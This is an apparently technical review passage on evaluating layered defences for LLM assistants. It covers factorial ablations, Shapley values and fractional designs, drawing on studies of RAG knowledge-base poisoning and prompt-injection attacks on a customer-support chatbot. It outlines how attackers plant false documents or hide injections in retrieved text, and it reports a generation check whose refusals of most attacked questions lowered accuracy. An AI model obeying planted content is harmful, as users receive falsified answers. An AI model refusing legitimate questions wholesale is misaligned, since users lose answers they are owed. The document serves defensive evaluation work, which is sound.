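Yingyan He's November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, reports a much larger interaction. It tests an assistant that answers questions about UK building standards, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The assistant uses passages from official documents and a graph of facts that a language model extracted from them. The attacker plants false documents in the collection.

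The defense has three layers. A retrieval filter lowers the ranking of passages from documents that are not on an approved list. A graph check deletes extracted facts that conflict with a table of official values. A generation check compares each sentence of the answer with the sources it cites. If the sources don't support a sentence, the check replaces the answer with advice to consult the original text.

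The system answered the same 150 questions three times under each of the eight combinations. The attacker had planted documents aimed at 72 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to those 72, counting refusals as wrong. A positive effect is therefore an improvement here.

| Other layers on | Without retrieval filter | With retrieval filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
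| None | 42.1 | 85.6 | +43.5 |
| Graph check | 44.9 | 84.3 | +39.4 |
| Generation check | 4.6 | 19.4 | +14.8 |
| Both | 6.9 | 16.7 | +9.7 |

The filter raised accuracy by 43.5 points on its own and by 14.8 with the generation check on. The thesis reports the difference, −28.7 points, as the interaction. The halved formula, averaged over both settings of the graph check, gives −14.6. The filter's main effect is +26.9 points, which is far from its effect under any of the four combinations of the other two components.

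The interaction here comes mainly from refusals, whereas LlamaFirewall's scanners interact because each leaves the other fewer attacks to stop. With the generation check on, the assistant refused between 68% and 80% of the attacked questions, so the user often received no answer even when the filter could supply clean sources. The same refusals brought the ASR to zero in both configurations that combined the filter with the generation check. Measuring only the ASR would have made the generation check look like a success, although it lowered accuracy in every context.

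He registered ten hypotheses, with their tests and thresholds, on October 4, 2026, before the first attack run. None of them concerned the interaction, so it is an exploratory finding, but it is far larger than the noise. The undefended assistant's accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.2% across three repeats, a spread of about 8 points. In two later batches, run after corrections to the other two layers, the filter's effect was 40.7 and 39.4 points alone, and 11.1 points both times with the generation check on.

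It is important to run all the configurations in one batch. Restarting the system between batches changed the outcome on 8 of the 72 attacked questions, and a paired test on all 72 needed a difference of only five to detect an effect. Comparing configurations from different batches could therefore have produced a false finding.

The filter helped in all four contexts the experiment tested, although no single number summarizes its effect. The generation check did harm in all four of its contexts, by 37.5 to 67.6 points. A developer choosing among these eight configurations could easily decide to switch the filter on and the generation check off. The thesis is therefore too pessimistic when it concludes that the layers interact so strongly that nobody can isolate the contribution of each.

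The graph check's effects ranged from −2.8 to +2.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It had little chance to do better, because it was built to catch false values and the attack in this experiment mostly made false claims about where a rule applies. He had also developed an attack that planted false values directly, but did not run the eight configurations against it. The attack he used was ideal for the filter, because none of the planted documents was on the approved list. An attacker who got a document onto the list might well have reversed the ranking of the two layers.

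### Where the results stop applying

A factorial experiment shows how each component's effect depends on the other components tested, but not how it depends on what the experimenter held fixed. In the thesis, all eight configurations ran on one system with one language model and faced only one of the thesis's attacks. Lee and colleagues tested two models, but the attacker wrote new messages for each, so chance variation in those messages contributes to the difference between the models. When they instead replayed a fixed set of 149 sessions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower ASR than GPT-5.4 mini, 8.7% against 11.4%.

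The experimenter can make the model or the attack another factor, as Lee and colleagues did with the accident scenario, but each added two-level factor doubles the number of configurations. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used this design to test manipulative prompts rather than safeguards. They combined two system prompts, one favoring truth and the other agreement with the user, with four kinds of pressure, such as insults and demands for obedience. Each kind of pressure was either present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. Their two question sets hold roughly 30,000 items, so testing every item under every combination would take nearly a million answers per model. Some effects changed sign from one model to another, which an experiment on a single model would have missed.

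He recommends full factorial designs to other researchers because they take little more work than changing one layer at a time. This is fair for three layers, since testing the bare system, the full stack and each single removal already takes five of the eight configurations. With ten components, the same tests take only 12 of 1,024 configurations. If Lee and colleagues had given each of their ten guardrails its own switch and kept 72 sessions per configuration, they would have needed 73,728 sessions per model for each pairing of scenario and advisor setting, or 294,912 for all four pairings. Some combinations would not have started, because certain guardrails require others and the simulator rejects configurations that lack them.

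Most of that effort would go toward effects that few developers would use. Ten components have 10 main effects and 45 two-way interactions, and the other 968 effects are interactions among three or more components. The control room experiment had only one such effect, the three-way interaction, and for both models it was close to the size of its standard error or smaller.

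## Dividing the credit when effects overlap

A full factorial experiment measures what each component does alongside every combination of the others. Many teams want a simpler result, with one figure per component and the figures adding up to the total gain. When effects overlap, neither standalone tests nor removal tests produce figures that add up this way.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests all eight combinations of three defense layers on a customer-support chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. The input layer checks the user's message against known attack phrases and runs a classifier on it. The context layer labels each piece of text with its source, tells the model to refuse orders from less trusted sources, and scans retrieved documents for known attacks. The output layer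 checks the finished answer for problems such as passages that closely match the system prompt.

The test set had 284 attacks, about a third of them hidden in documents, and 224 harmless questions. The figures are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Layers on | ASR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
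| Input and context | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The full stack lowers the ASR by 60.1 points. The layers' individual figures add up to something else:

| Layer | Gain when added to the bare chatbot | Loss when removed from the full stack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 27.2 | 11.1 |
| Context | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| Output | 32.8 | 20.2 |
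| Total | 79.6 | 46.7 |

The standalone gains add up to 19.5 points more than the full stack's gain, because several layers are credited with stopping the same attacks. The removal losses add up to 13.4 points less than the full stack's gain, so those points aren't credited to any layer.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value is a compromise between these figures. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to divide winnings among players who cooperate. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a defense stack, the players are components, a coalition is the set of components that are on, and the winnings are the drop in ASR.

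Suppose a team installs the three layers one at a time and credits each with the drop in ASR when it arrives. There are six possible orders. (This is the order of installation. A request always passes through the layers in the same sequence.)

| Order of installation | Input | Context | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, context, output | 27.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Input, output, context | 27.2 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
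| Context, input, output | 20.3 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
| Context, output, input | 11.1 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| Output, input, context | 11.9 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Output, context, input | 11.1 | 16.2 | 32.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18.1 | 16.5 | 25.5 |

Every row adds up to 60.1 points, so the averages do too. Listing the orders becomes impractical with more components, since ten can be installed in 3.6 million ways. The usual formula groups together the orders that give a component the same context:

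Shapley value of component i = sum over every set S of other components of [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ ASR with S on − ASR with S and i on ]

Here k is the number of components, |S| is the number in the set S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S are added before component i. With three components, that share is 1/3 when no other component is on, 1/6 for each context with one other on, and 1/3 when both others are on. The input layer's value is therefore 27.2/3 + 20.3/6 + 11.9/6 + 11.1/3 = 18.1.

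A layer's main effect is the average of its effects in the same four contexts, each weighted 1/4. Counting reductions in ASR as positive, the main effects are 17.6 points for the input layer, 16.0 for the context layer and 25.0 for the output layer. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, and Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare it with the Shapley value and several alternatives. Main effects need not add up to the total gain, and here their sum is 1.5 points less than the total.

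With three components, the Shapley value and the main effect always differ by the same amount for every component (0.5 points here), so they produce the same ranking. With more components the rankings can differ, because the two averages use more disparate weights. In a stack of ten, the Shapley value gives a component's standalone effect and its removal effect a weight of 1/10 each, while the main effect gives them 1/512 each.

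These uneven weights make the Shapley value more sensitive to noise. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on valuing individual pieces of training data, proves that equal weights are the most robust to noisy measurements. If every configuration faces the same number of attacks, the standard error of a Shapley value is about 5% larger than that of a main effect when there are three components, and about 3.4 times as large when there are ten.

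### What the axioms guarantee

People often justify the Shapley value by its axioms, because no other way of dividing the gain satisfies all of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, list four. The credits must add up to the total gain. Two components that have the same effect in every context must get the same credit, and a component that never changes the result must get none. Finally, when two measures are added together, each component's credit for the combined measure must equal the sum of its credits for the two.

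For an ASR in percentage points, the last condition means that a layer's credit over a mixed set of attacks is the weighted average of its credit for typed attacks and its credit for attacks hidden in documents. A team that kept the results for each kind of attack can therefore recalculate the credit for a different mix without running anything again.

Removal losses and main effects also meet every condition except the first, so the choice depends on whether the figures have to add up. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that they should. Writing about input variables in statistical models, they see no reason to expect importance to be additive when variables interact. They also question why anyone should care how a variable behaves in the many poor versions of a model that nobody would use. They prefer a version of the removal figure because it has a plain meaning, which is how much worse the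 predictions get without the variable.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise the related objection that a Shapley value does not correspond to any specific action. The input layer's Shapley value is 18.1 points, but its effects in the four contexts are 27.2, 20.3, 11.9 and 11.1 points.

This matters if the chatbot's owner can keep only two layers. The context layer has the lowest Shapley value, so the owner might drop it, which would leave an ASR of 26.7%. Dropping the input layer instead would leave an ASR of 22.4% and save more time, since the input layer adds a median of 20.5 milliseconds to each request and the context layer adds 11.5. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that ranking items by Shapley value does not reliably find the best subset, and that an item can have a positive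 value even if it adds nothing once the others are present.

Removal figures can also mislead, because safeguards that can replace each other get little credit. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. This is reasonable for sharing out a bonus or a research budget, but it shouldn't be used to decide which safeguards to switch off.

Kumar and colleagues raise the further problem that credit depends on what counts as one component. In the invented example, the filter and the safety instructions each have a Shapley value of 11 points. Suppose the team installs a second, identical copy of the filter. The copy doesn't change the ASR of any configuration that already has a filter, but the instructions' value falls to 8 points and the two filters get 7 each. Counting the same safeguard twice has raised its total credit from 11 to 14 points.

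A team could meet this problem in the chatbot's input layer, where the phrase list and the classifier could have separate switches. One remedy is the Owen value, a variant described by Naudot and colleagues, which divides the credit first among groups of components that someone has to choose, and then within each group. If the two filters form a group, they share 11 points and the instructions keep their 11.

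### Adding points or multiplying ratios

Ahmed and colleagues claim in their abstract that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual contributions. This is false in percentage points, because the combined gain is 60.1 points and the standalone gains add up to 79.6. The combined gain could not have exceeded that sum, since only 71.4 points were available.

The comparison changes if the layers' effects multiply, as in the calculation for LlamaFirewall's two scanners. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this arithmetic for layered defenses that fail independently. Alone, the input layer lets through 62% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (44.2 divided by 71.4), the context layer 73%, and the output layer 54%. Multiplying the three shares gives 24%, and 24% of 71.4 is 17.3.

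| Layers on | ASR if the gains added up | ASR if the shares multiplied | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and context | 24.6% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Input and output | 11.4% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Context and output | 19.0% | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| All three | −8.2% | 17.3% | 11.3% |

The sign of an interaction can depend entirely on the scale. Every combination does worse than it would if the layers' separate effects added, so the layers overlap. But the full stack does better than it would if those effects multiplied, and in this sense the claim in the abstract is right. The input layer removes fewer points when added last than when added first (11.1 against 27.2), but it stops a larger share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (50% against 38%). The same is true of the other two layers.

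The 6-point advantage over multiplication is not very secure. It amounts to about 17 of the 284 attacks, or roughly two standard errors if each configuration's result is treated as an independent sample, and it doesn't appear in every pair of layers. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the benefit of layering to attacks entering the chatbot at different points. That should favor pairing the input layer, which sees only typed text, with the context layer, which also scans documents, but this pair almost exactly matches the multiplied figure. The context and output pair does better than multiplication, and the input and output pair does worse.

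Other work gives reason to expect a stack to stop fewer attacks than the product predicts. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, uses the same rule but warns that layers that interpret a message's meaning in similar ways may miss the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) estimated the ASR of an assembled stack from safeguards measured one at a time. The estimate was lower than the stack's measured ASR in every comparison precise enough to show which was higher.

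Percentage points remain the right unit when a decision depends on how many attacks get through. If the chatbot faces 10,000 attempts a month like those in the test, removing the input layer lets through about 1,110 more, and the owner can compare that harm with the layer's cost.

Ratios make more sense when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, an attacker needs about 9 attempts on average against an ASR of 11.3%, and about 4.5 against 22.4%. Lowering the ASR from 2% to 1% removes only one point but doubles the expected number of attempts from 50 to 100. Ratios may also carry over better to a model that resists more attacks on its own. If the bare chatbot's ASR were only 20%, the input layer could not remove 27 points, but it might still stop 38% of the attacks that would have succeeded. A team would need to test that assumption, since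 the attacks that still succeed against the stronger model may also be harder for the layer to catch.

Shapley values also work on the ratio scale if the team first takes the logarithm of each ASR, which turns multiplication into addition. The full stack divides the chatbot's ASR by 6.3, with the input layer credited for a factor of 1.70, the context layer for 1.72 and the output layer for 2.16. The context layer is now slightly ahead of the input layer, although it was behind when credit was measured in points. The margin is far too small to matter in itself, but the reversal shows that the axioms don't settle the ranking. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports similar instability in the valuation of training data. With either Shapley or Banzhaf values, transforming the measured quantity could change the ranking of the data even if the transformation preserved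 the quantity's order.

### A false positive rate that is too low

The chatbot table gives the full stack a false positive rate of 4.8%, which cannot be right. Ahmed and colleagues count a harmless question as a false positive if any layer blocks or alters it. A question that the input layer blocks never reaches the later layers, so they cannot reverse the block. The full stack's rate must therefore be at least as high as the 5.1% for the input layer alone and the 5.8% for the input and context layers together.

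Ahmed and colleagues present the low rate as a notable result. They attribute it to the context layer stopping injections before they reach the output layer, which then blocks fewer borderline questions. But the harmless questions contain no injections. The context layer's labels might change the chatbot's answers, and therefore which answers the output layer blocks. That could explain why the full stack has a lower rate than the input and output layers without the context layer (6.9%), but not why its rate is below that of the input layer alone.

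The discrepancy is only about two questions in 224, but sampling error is still a poor explanation because every configuration received the same questions and the input layer reads them before the model runs. Perhaps the layers' thresholds differed between configurations, or the table contains a mistake. The attack counts are also inconsistent, since the three sources described supply 2,240 attacks but the dataset table lists 2,840. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on ASR differences of a few points, though they don't prove that the ASRs are wrong.

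Anyone can run the same check on a published ablation. If layers can only block requests, and adding one doesn't change what the others receive, the stack's FPR must lie between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. For the chatbot, that range is 6.7% to 13.1%. Shapley values don't reveal faulty figures, because the credits calculated from them still add up to the reported total.

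### Thirty-two versions of an agent

Some safety researchers already use Shapley values, but for other purposes. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses them to credit each type of attack for how much it helps a developer build a defense. Research on how well agents perform tasks provides a useful example of an exact calculation with more than three components.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers commonly add to an agent. Each is a block of instructions in the system prompt. Planning tells the agent to plan its next steps, tool use lets it search for information, memory has it track what it has found, structured reasoning sets a format for its thinking, and reflection asks it to assess its progress. In the main experiment, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark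 that requires combining facts from several documents. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. The score was 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five.

Each component has 16 contexts, one for each combination of the other four. The Shapley values below are Liu's, and the other columns follow from the 32 published scores.

| Component | Shapley value | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Contexts in which it raised the score |
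|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.105 | +0.237 | 16 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | −0.067 | +0.094 | 11 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | −0.072 | +0.107 | 10 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.104 | +0.063 | 3 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.080 | +0.027 | 1 |

The average is a fair summary for tool use and planning, but it is close to useless for reflection. Reflection's average is near zero, which suggests that it does nothing, yet its measured effects range from a loss of 0.072 to a gain of 0.107. Structured reasoning has a positive average, but adding it to tool use alone, the best of all 32 configurations, lowered the score.

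It is unclear how many of these sign changes are real, because the 32 scores come from a single random seed. When Liu repeated some configurations with ten seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.233 instead of 0.284. That difference of about 0.05 is as large as many of the effects in question. None of the 20 largest reversals that Liu examined individually remained statistically significant after correction for the 325 comparisons.

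Liu also compared two models to test whether interactions help predict a configuration's score. One used a constant and the five main effects, and the other added an interaction for each of the ten pairs of components. Liu fitted each model to 31 configurations, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for all 32. The main-effects model explained 87% of the variation in the held-out scores, and the pairwise model explained 75%. The pairwise model fitted the training data slightly better, but it was partly fitting noise because it had 16 parameters and there were only 32 noisy scores.

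Liu's conclusion that developers can assess each component's value independently is too strong, because tool use alone explains 86% of the variation in the 32 scores. The other four main effects account for only about two-fifths of the rest. The tool-use block also contains the instructions for submitting a final answer, as Liu acknowledges, so agents without it were at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to searching. Main effects will predict a defense stack's results equally well if one safeguard dominates it, but the effects of the chatbot's three layers are much closer in size.

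In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, a different combination did best. Tool use, structured reasoning and reflection together solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tool use alone. In the published scores, adding reflection to tool use raises the result to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%. These scores contradict Liu's claim that a developer who started from tool use and kept only additions that helped would get stuck at 22%.

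### When "off" means a weaker model

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to divide the credit for upgrading modules rather than adding them. Their benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. An "off" module runs on the small model Llama 3 8B, and an "on" module runs on the model under test. In mathematics, replacing Llama 3 8B with Qwen2.5-32B in all four modules raised accuracy from 18.0% to 86.6%, and the action module's Shapley value accounted for 48.3 of those 68.6 points.

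Yang and colleagues then used the values to assemble agents from modules running on different models, with mixed results. On four of seven kinds of task, the assembled agent beat every agent that used one model throughout, by 1.5 to 5.8 points. On two, it matched the best single-model agent. In mathematics it scored 83.8%, lower than using Qwen2.5-32B for every module. They describe the values as a reliable guide for choosing modules, but the values came from agents that combined one tested model with Llama 3 8B, so they could not measure how well modules from several stronger models would work together.

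The values also depend on the fallback. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the fallback on a robot cooperation task, the values changed. For reasoning, 92% of pairs of tested models kept their order, but for reflection only 58% did, which is not much better than chance. Similarly, if a team "removes" a classifier by falling back on a list of banned words, the classifier's credit would depend on how good the list is.

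## Testing a chosen fraction of the combinations

Shapley values and main effects both need a result for every combination of components. Seven components have 128 combinations and fifteen have 32,768. A stack can easily have fifteen components if a team counts each prompt paragraph, threshold and tool-call rule separately.

Most of the results from testing every combination would serve only to measure interactions among three or more components, so a fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset. As a result, some effects are aliased, meaning the experiment can estimate only their sum or difference.

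*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes four chemistry runs in which the higher temperature always goes with less catalyst and the lower temperature with more, so no analysis can show which of the two changed the yield. A team that releases a new system prompt and a new filter threshold together has the same problem. A well-chosen fraction of the combinations avoids this by pairing each important effect with one that is probably close to zero.

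### What a fraction saves

Testing a fraction of the combinations reduces the number of configurations to set up, but not the number of attacks needed for a given precision. Each main effect estimate uses all the results, so if the attacks are independent, its precision depends on the total number of attacks. Sixteen configurations with 80 attacks each give 1,280 results, and so do all 128 configurations of seven components with 10 attacks each. If changing the configuration only means editing a settings file, the second plan takes about as much work and leaves no effects aliased.

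Testing a fraction of the combinations is worthwhile when each configuration requires its own work, such as retraining a model, recalibrating a threshold or developing new attacks. It also helps when every configuration should face the whole attack set, since ten attacks cannot represent the many ways of attacking a system.

### Building a half fraction

The control room experiment of Lee and colleagues covered all eight combinations of three factors, so we can check what testing only half of them would have shown. The factors are scenario (S), advisor (A) and guardrails (G). A plus sign means that there is an accident for S, that the advisor is present for A, and that the guardrails are on for G.

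The NIST handbook chapter *Process Improvement* shows how to build a half fraction of three factors. The experimenter lists the four combinations of two factors, then multiplies the two signs in each combination to set the third factor. Here the rule is G = SA.

| Scenario (S) | Advisor (A) | Guardrails (G = SA) | ASR, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | + | 20.8% |
| + | − | − | 23.6% |
| − | + | − | 18.1% |
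| + | + | + | 29.2% |

The rule also determines which effects are aliased. Any column of signs multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, which NIST writes as I. Multiplying both sides of G = SA by G therefore gives the defining relation:

I = SAG

Multiplying the defining relation by an effect gives that effect's alias:

S = AG, A = SG, G = SA

The guardrail column is identical to the column for the interaction between scenario and advisor, so the effect calculated from it is the guardrails' main effect plus that interaction. For the four combinations left out, which have the defining relation I = −SAG, the same calculation gives the main effect minus the interaction.

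### Opposite answers from the two halves

For GPT-5.4 mini, the two halves and the full grid give these effects on the ASR, in percentage points:

| Main effect | Half with I = SAG | Half with I = −SAG | Full grid | Aliased interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | +4.2 | −18.1 | −6.9 | Scenario × advisor, +11.1 |
| Advisor | +1.4 | −6.9 | −2.8 | Guardrails × scenario, +4.2 |
| Accident | +6.9 | +20.8 | +13.9 | Guardrails × advisor, −6.9 |

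A team that ran only the first half would conclude that the guardrails raise the ASR by 4.2 points, while a team that ran only the second would conclude that they lower it by 18.1. Both estimates are 11.1 points away from the full-grid effect, entirely because of an interaction that doesn't involve the guardrails.

Each half-grid effect has a standard error of about 5 points if the sessions are independent, so +4.2 could be noise around zero. Running more sessions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

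On Claude Haiku 4.5, the guardrail effect is −3.8 points in the first half, +8.0 in the second and +2.1 in the full grid. A team that ran only the first half on both models would report that the guardrails hurt GPT-5.4 mini and help Claude Haiku 4.5, the reverse of the full-grid result.

The other complete grids described earlier allow the same check. In He's thesis on building regulations, the graph check changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. With one half fraction, the estimate would have been a 14.3-point drop, and with the other a 14.9-point gain, because the graph check's alias is the large interaction between the retrieval filter and the generation check. In Ahmed and colleagues' customer-support chatbot, the estimated reduction in ASR from the context layer would have been 9.9 or 22.1 points, depending on the half, instead of 16.0. The input layer's estimate would have been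 within 0.2 points of the correct value, but only because its alias happened to be small.

### Resolution

The resolution of a fraction is the length of the shortest string of factors in its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. SAG has three letters, so the half fraction above has resolution III. The last two columns show the smallest standard fractions that NIST lists.

| Resolution | Closest aliases of main effects | Closest aliases of two-way interactions | Configurations for 7 components | Configurations for 10 components |
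|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects | 8 | 16 |
| IV | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions | 16 | 32 |
| V or higher | Four-way or higher interactions | Three-way or higher interactions | 64 | 128 |

Resolution IV is often a good compromise for a defense stack. It keeps two-way interactions, which are common when safeguards overlap, from distorting the estimates of main effects, and it needs only a small fraction of the full grid's configurations. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) recommends designs of this kind for online experiments, with seven factors in 16 configurations as its example. The paper acknowledges that these designs leave the interactions themselves unidentified. Its own test on a language model used all 16 combinations of only four prompt factors.

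Two fractions of the same size and resolution can still differ in quality. NIST's example for eight factors starts with all 32 combinations of factors 1 to 5 and sets the other three by multiplication:

6 = 345, 7 = 1245, 8 = 1235

The shortest string in the full defining relation has four digits, so the resolution is IV. Of the 28 two-way interactions, 15 are aliased with one another. The other 13 are those that involve factor 1 or factor 2, and they are aliased only with interactions among three or more factors. A team should therefore assign the components most likely to interact to factors 1 and 2. NIST considers another set of rules that also has 32 configurations and resolution IV, but it aliases 23 of the 28 interactions with one another. Taking the rules from a published table is safer than inventing them.

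### Eleven components in twelve configurations

R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published an even more economical family of designs in 1946. The number of configurations is a multiple of four, and a 12-configuration design can test up to 11 components. In NIST's version, one configuration has every component on. The next has this pattern:

− + − + + + − − − + −

Each of the remaining ten shifts the previous pattern one place to the right and moves its last sign to the front. Each component is then on in six configurations and off in six.

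Removing 11 components one at a time from the full stack also takes 12 configurations, but it estimates each effect by comparing one configuration with one other, whereas a Plackett-Burman design compares six with six. With the same number of attacks per configuration, the Plackett-Burman standard errors are about 2.4 times smaller. A removal study would need six times as many attacks to match that precision. However, the Plackett-Burman estimate is a component's average effect across configurations that mostly lack about half the components, while removal measures its effect in the full stack.

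These designs have resolution III, and their aliases are more complicated than those of the half fraction. Each component's estimate includes one third of every interaction between two other components, either added or subtracted. An interaction of 11.1 points, as in the control room, would shift the estimate for each of the nine uninvolved components by 3.7 points.

Such errors may not cancel out, because overlapping safeguards tend to have positive interactions. In NIST's version, the estimate for each component includes 45 interactions between other components, 30 with a plus sign and 15 with a minus sign. If all 45 were +1 point, every component would appear to lower the ASR by 5 points less than it does. NIST recommends the designs for finding large main effects when all interactions are negligible by comparison, and overlapping safeguards may not meet that condition.

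### Fold-over

A fold-over is a second set of configurations that can separate aliased effects. In *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, Li and Lin (2003) define it as the original design with the signs reversed in one or more columns. In the simplest version, the experimenter reverses every column, so each component that was on in a configuration is now off, and vice versa.

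Reversing the signs in two columns leaves their product unchanged. If the first set gives a main effect plus some two-way interactions, its mirror image gives the main effect minus the same interactions. The average of the two estimates is the main effect alone, and half their difference is the combined contribution of the interactions.

The two halves of the control room grid are mirror images. Averaging their guardrail effects, +4.2 and −18.1, gives the full-grid value of −6.9, apart from rounding. Combining mirror-image halves protects main effects from two-way interactions, which *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes as a well-known guarantee of the method.

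*Create a Foldover Design* (2025), a manual page for the statistics program JMP, recommends fold-over especially after a Plackett-Burman design. For 11 components, the original and added runs total 24 configurations. The page's example marks the new runs as a separate block, so that the analysis can allow for a general difference between the two batches. Each component is on in half of each batch, so a shift that affected the whole second batch equally would not bias any component's main effect. A restart that changed how one component behaved could still bias that component's main effect.

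A full fold-over leaves the two-way interactions aliased with one another. If the team suspects a particular component, it can instead reverse only that component's column. This separates the component's main effect and all its two-way interactions from other main effects and two-way interactions, but does less to separate the other components' effects. Li and Lin worked out the best columns to reverse for designs with 16 and 32 runs.

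### When the assumptions hold

Testing only a fraction of the combinations relies on three assumptions: only a few components have large effects, interactions among many components are small, and interactions occur mainly between components that also have large main effects. These assumptions come largely from experience with industrial and agricultural experiments, and evidence from language models only partly supports them.

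Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) ran the largest test in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They asked two models to complete "3+2=" after a prompt that could contain one of seven instructions and any of ten worked examples, half of them wrong. They ran all 8,192 combinations rather than a fraction, which was feasible because the model had to generate only one token for each. The score was the probability that the model would answer "5", divided by that probability when the model was given only the question.

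Main effects explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding interactions among up to four worked examples raised these figures to about 85% and 80%. Lauziere and colleagues also found that the main effects almost matched the components' Shapley values, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.997.

A model that fits well overall can still make large errors on particular configurations. The bare system, which receives only the question, has a score of exactly 1 by definition, but the main-effects model predicts 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is one of the configurations a defense team most needs to know about.

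Part of the reason is probably that the researchers' models included interactions between examples but not between an instruction and an example. The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average score to about 0.2. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a wrong example that lowered the score by 0.75 points on average could not have lowered it nearly as much after that instruction. A safeguard that stops almost every attack would limit the effects of the other safeguards in the same way.

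The complete safety grids show a similar pattern. Main effects account for about 96% of the variation among the eight results for the customer-support chatbot, 94% for the building-regulations assistant and 57% for GPT-5.4 mini in the control room. In all three, the three-way interaction accounts for less than 1%. Ignoring high-order interactions is therefore reasonable, at least in stacks like these, but ignoring two-way interactions is not. For the building-regulations assistant, a half fraction's estimate of the graph check's effect would have been off by more than 14 points, because a moderate interaction between two powerful layers was much larger than the graph check's main effect.

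The evidence on where interactions occur is mixed. In the thesis, the large interaction was between the two layers with the largest main effects, as the assumption predicts, so an analyst who saw a surprising result for the graph check could have guessed its source. A similar guess would have been much harder in the control room, where the largest interaction involved the advisor, whose main effect of −2.8 points was smaller than its standard error. The results from Lauziere and colleagues cannot settle the question, because one of their methods considered an interaction only if its main effects were already in the model.

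Three components are too few to show whether only a handful of parts in a large stack matter. All three of the chatbot's layers had substantial effects, while in Liu's experiment on agents, one component had a much larger effect than any of the other four.

### Fifteen instructions in 21 prompts

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) tested a fraction of the possible combinations in *TCARD*. They screened 15 short instructions, such as "Think through this step by step," that might help the small model Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems. Long prompts can confuse a model, so they required every prompt to contain exactly three instructions, which left 455 possible prompts. Each design tested 21 of these on the same 200 problems.

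The fractions described above don't fit this limit, because they switch each component on about half the time. Xie and colleagues instead used an algorithm to choose prompts so that each instruction appeared about equally often, as did each pair of instructions. A similar design could suit a defense stack that can run only three checks at once without becoming too slow.

Because of the limit, adding one instruction means leaving out another, so each measured effect is relative to the average instruction. If all 15 instructions helped equally, every measured effect would be zero. The design also provides almost no information about interactions. The 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of instructions, so at least 42 pairs never appeared.

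Xie and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing the 21 prompts, including three versions of their own method that they tuned with a small pilot study. With each of these three versions, they found that telling the model to set up equations, or to organize the information in a table, lowered its accuracy.

They then tested each design's predictions on new problems by combining the three instructions that looked most harmful into one prompt and the three that looked most helpful into another. For eight of the nine designs, the "harmful" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points from a baseline of about 83%. The exception was the tuned version that had fitted its own data best. The "helpful" prompts raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so none of them clearly worked.

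A random choice of 21 prompts did about as well as the tuned versions. Its harmful prompt lost 6.7 points and its helpful one gained 1.1. Xie and colleagues object that a user could not have trusted the random design in advance, because only one instruction stood out in its analysis. Their point about confidence is reasonable, but the test on new problems is little evidence that their method chooses better instructions.

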